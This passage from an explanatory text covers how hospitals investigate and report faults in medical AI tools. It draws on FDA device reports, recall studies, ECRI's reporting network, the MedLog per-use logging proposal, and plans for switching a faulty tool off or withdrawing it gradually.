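4. **Repeat the analysis.** The company runs the same version on the same scan, with and without the analyst's work. If only the analyst's version is negative, the error probably came from the analyst. (A language model would need several runs.)
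5. **Ask why nobody caught the mistake.** The software may have shown the analyst a misleading picture, or the company may have had no second check.
6. **Look for other patients.** The company rechecks a sample of that analyst's other results and similar scans.
7. **Fix the cause and test the fix.** The hospital reports the incident, tells the patient what happened and later confirms that the change worked.

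Babic and colleagues argue that the company misclassified this event as an injury, since the device did not cause it. That view seems too narrow, because the hospital had bought a result that depended on both the software and the analyst, and US rules list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event. But they are right that the entry would mislead someone counting injuries caused by AI. They would like an independent investigation of serious cases before anyone files a report, which would also keep the manufacturer from judging its own product.

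Investigating a single patient's case can also miss the cause. Noori and colleagues needed records from many patients to find that a low BEACON score could reflect an old lactate test. An investigator with only one patient's record might have concluded that the patient had looked well.

### What the reports to the FDA contain

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), researchers reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%), and another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

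Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and most reports involved either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a home blood glucose monitor. A hospital can therefore learn very little from these reports about sepsis alerts or X-ray tools. All the reports omitted the event's location, 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date.

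The categories were unreliable too. Two reports were filed as deaths, but neither indicated that the device was involved. Two others described a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts. These were filed as malfunctions because nobody was seriously hurt, although another such failure could be fatal.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 of the 691 devices it covered: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

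The most serious injuries that Reuters describes involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries.

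The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. Surgeons may have used TruDi more often after 2021. TruDi guided instruments before it had any AI, so an error about an instrument's position could have come from the older part of the system.

Hospitals often can't resolve such disputes from outside. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

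### What recalls add

Under US law, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, as well as the removal of a product. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies normally start recalls themselves and that the FDA rarely has to order one. It analyzes 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design caused 68 of them (42%), compared with 7% of recalls of other devices cleared by the same route. The difference is unsurprising, since many AI devices consist only of software. In 37 recalls (23%), the company was still investigating the cause.

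Many of the faults are ordinary software errors. The benefit-risk study lists recalls of software that could display images flipped or open another patient's scan when a doctor compared two scans.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* linked 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, 43.4% of which came within a year of clearance. That is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. It is probably inflated, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

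*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. The link between recalls and missing information on clinical studies was much less certain. Devices without this information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

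### Why these counts cannot give a rate of harm

Calculating a tool's rate of harm requires the number of patients harmed and the number of times clinicians used the tool. The FDA's database doesn't record how often a tool was used. It also can't provide an accurate count of patients harmed, because some harms are missing from it, some incidents appear more than once, and many reports don't establish the cause.

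Suppose hospitals report 20 injuries with tool A and five with tool B, but clinicians used A a million times and B only 50,000 times. Tool A has more reported injuries but a lower reported rate, at two per 100,000 uses compared with ten for B. If staff reported half of the injuries with A and a tenth of those with B, the true rates are 4 and 100 per 100,000. Because reporting is uneven, a careful manufacturer that reports every injury can easily look more dangerous than a careless one.

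In ECRI's survey, 9% of respondents (about 11 people) said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This figure can't be used to calculate the share of patients or AI outputs affected.

### ECRI's reporting network

On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network is free and confidential, and has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. It now covers AI tools in general, including chatbots and software that drafts notes from conversations. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue public warnings about hazards.

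The first AI reports had arrived by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, also said that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, but he gave no timetable.

The network is well suited to detecting a fault that several hospitals have each seen once. It can't measure how common the fault is, because reporting is voluntary. It also depends on staff recognising an AI error. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* reports ECRI's advice to encourage staff to speak up about AI problems and to investigate the concerns they raise.

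### A log of every use

Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, that would record each use of a medical AI model without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. Each entry has nine fields:

- a header with the time and an identifying number;
- the model and its version;
- the person or program that called the model;
- the patient or other subject of the output;
- the inputs;
- intermediate material, such as documents the model retrieved;
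- the output that people saw;
- the outcome, where the hospital can link it;
- feedback from users.

Such a log would supply the missing count of uses. It could also show when a tool raised no alert, but only if the hospital records those outputs too. In Bern, the log held a prediction for every patient every five minutes, with or without an alarm. In a pilot of a tetanus tool in Vietnam, the system created an entry only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so investigators could not have used those entries to study the low scores of patients who later got worse.

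Logging everything takes a lot of storage. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 entries for 212 patients, or about 1,060 per patient. Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to data instead of copies, keeping detailed entries for a shorter time than summaries, and logging only a sample of routine use. But a hospital that keeps one entry in 100 will probably have discarded the one it needs after an injury. If it keeps full details only for high-risk outputs, it loses most of the detail about falsely reassuring ones. Keeping a brief entry for every output, with the version, score and time, seems a better compromise.

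The log also creates a privacy risk, because it can hold patients' identities, clinical details and a record of how each clinician behaved. An attacker might use detailed entries to work out whose data trained the model, or to copy the model itself. Noori and colleagues call for the log to have the same protections as health records, with limits on who can see the entries. Clinicians may still worry that managers or lawyers will use the log against them, so the hospital should set rules on such use before logging starts.

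### Where the law requires a report

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules cover software only if the law treats it as a medical device, which excludes many note-drafting tools. In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

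Individual incident reports will always miss faults such as a badly calibrated risk estimate of 80%. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on significant changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the tool's performance. These reports would reveal more than waiting for injuries, though regulators would still depend on manufacturers to look for faults in their own tools.

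### Preparing to switch a tool off

The team should fix its stopping criteria before launch, when nobody has a failing project to defend. For the X-ray tool, they might be:

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A score appears on the wrong patient's film | Switch off at once | Any radiologist on duty |
| The control chart passes its limit and nobody can explain why within a week | Suspend the tool | Head of radiology |
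| A repaired version fails the local test again | Withdraw it permanently | Medical director |

Health Data Management distinguishes three powers that a hospital has to assign: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. Someone who can override the tool has to be present at all hours, including overnight. The decision to restart can wait for a person who has seen the investigation and, ideally, did not choose the product.

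Each tool also needs a fallback that staff have practised. When the X-ray tool is off, the list returns to order of arrival and emergency doctors phone about urgent films. The hospital could practise this by switching the tool off for one planned shift every few months, with extra staff available, and timing how long films wait. The drill might also reveal practical problems, such as night staff not knowing which number to phone.

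After a serious fault, the hospital has to review past outputs, starting from the last date on which it knows the tool worked. Suppose it discovers a fault in the drafting tool after 30 days. At 1,000 notes a day and five minutes a note, checking every note would take 2,500 hours. If the log shows that the faulty version ran for only six days and the fault affects only patients on blood thinners, who account for 5% of notes, there are 300 notes to check, or 25 hours of work.

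The hospital should contact the patients whose care the fault may have changed, explain what happened and say whether they need a test or a new prescription. If a wrong dose could hurt someone this week, the hospital should phone them before the review is finished. It should not write to all 30,000 patients, though that would be simpler, because most of the letters would cause worry for no benefit.

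### When staff have come to depend on the tool

Switching off a faulty tool immediately can be more dangerous than leaving it on for a while. Suppose a sepsis tool used to catch 60 of every 100 cases and now catches 50. Nurses stopped screening patients when the tool arrived, and they are now so out of practice that they would catch only 30. Two weeks of training and extra staff would raise that to 55. If the hospital switches the tool off today, it will miss 20 more cases per 100 until the nurses are ready. It would be safer to warn staff, have nurses resume screening alongside the tool, and switch the tool off after two weeks.

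Gradual withdrawal isn't right for every fault. A hospital should immediately switch off a tool that shows one patient's score on another's record, because staff can't tell which scores to believe. A gradual withdrawal also needs a fixed end date, because otherwise waiting until the nurses are ready can become an excuse to keep a bad tool for a year.

A hospital may depend on a tool because its clinicians have lost skill, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, or because it has reduced its staff. If a breast screening programme cut its radiologists' hours by 44%, the saving in the Swedish trial, and then lost the software, they would have to do about 79% more reading than the day before. The programme could prepare by keeping some of the spare hours, arranging help from another hospital in advance, or deciding which examinations it would postpone. All three reduce the savings that justified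 buying the software, so the team should include their cost when deciding whether to adopt it.
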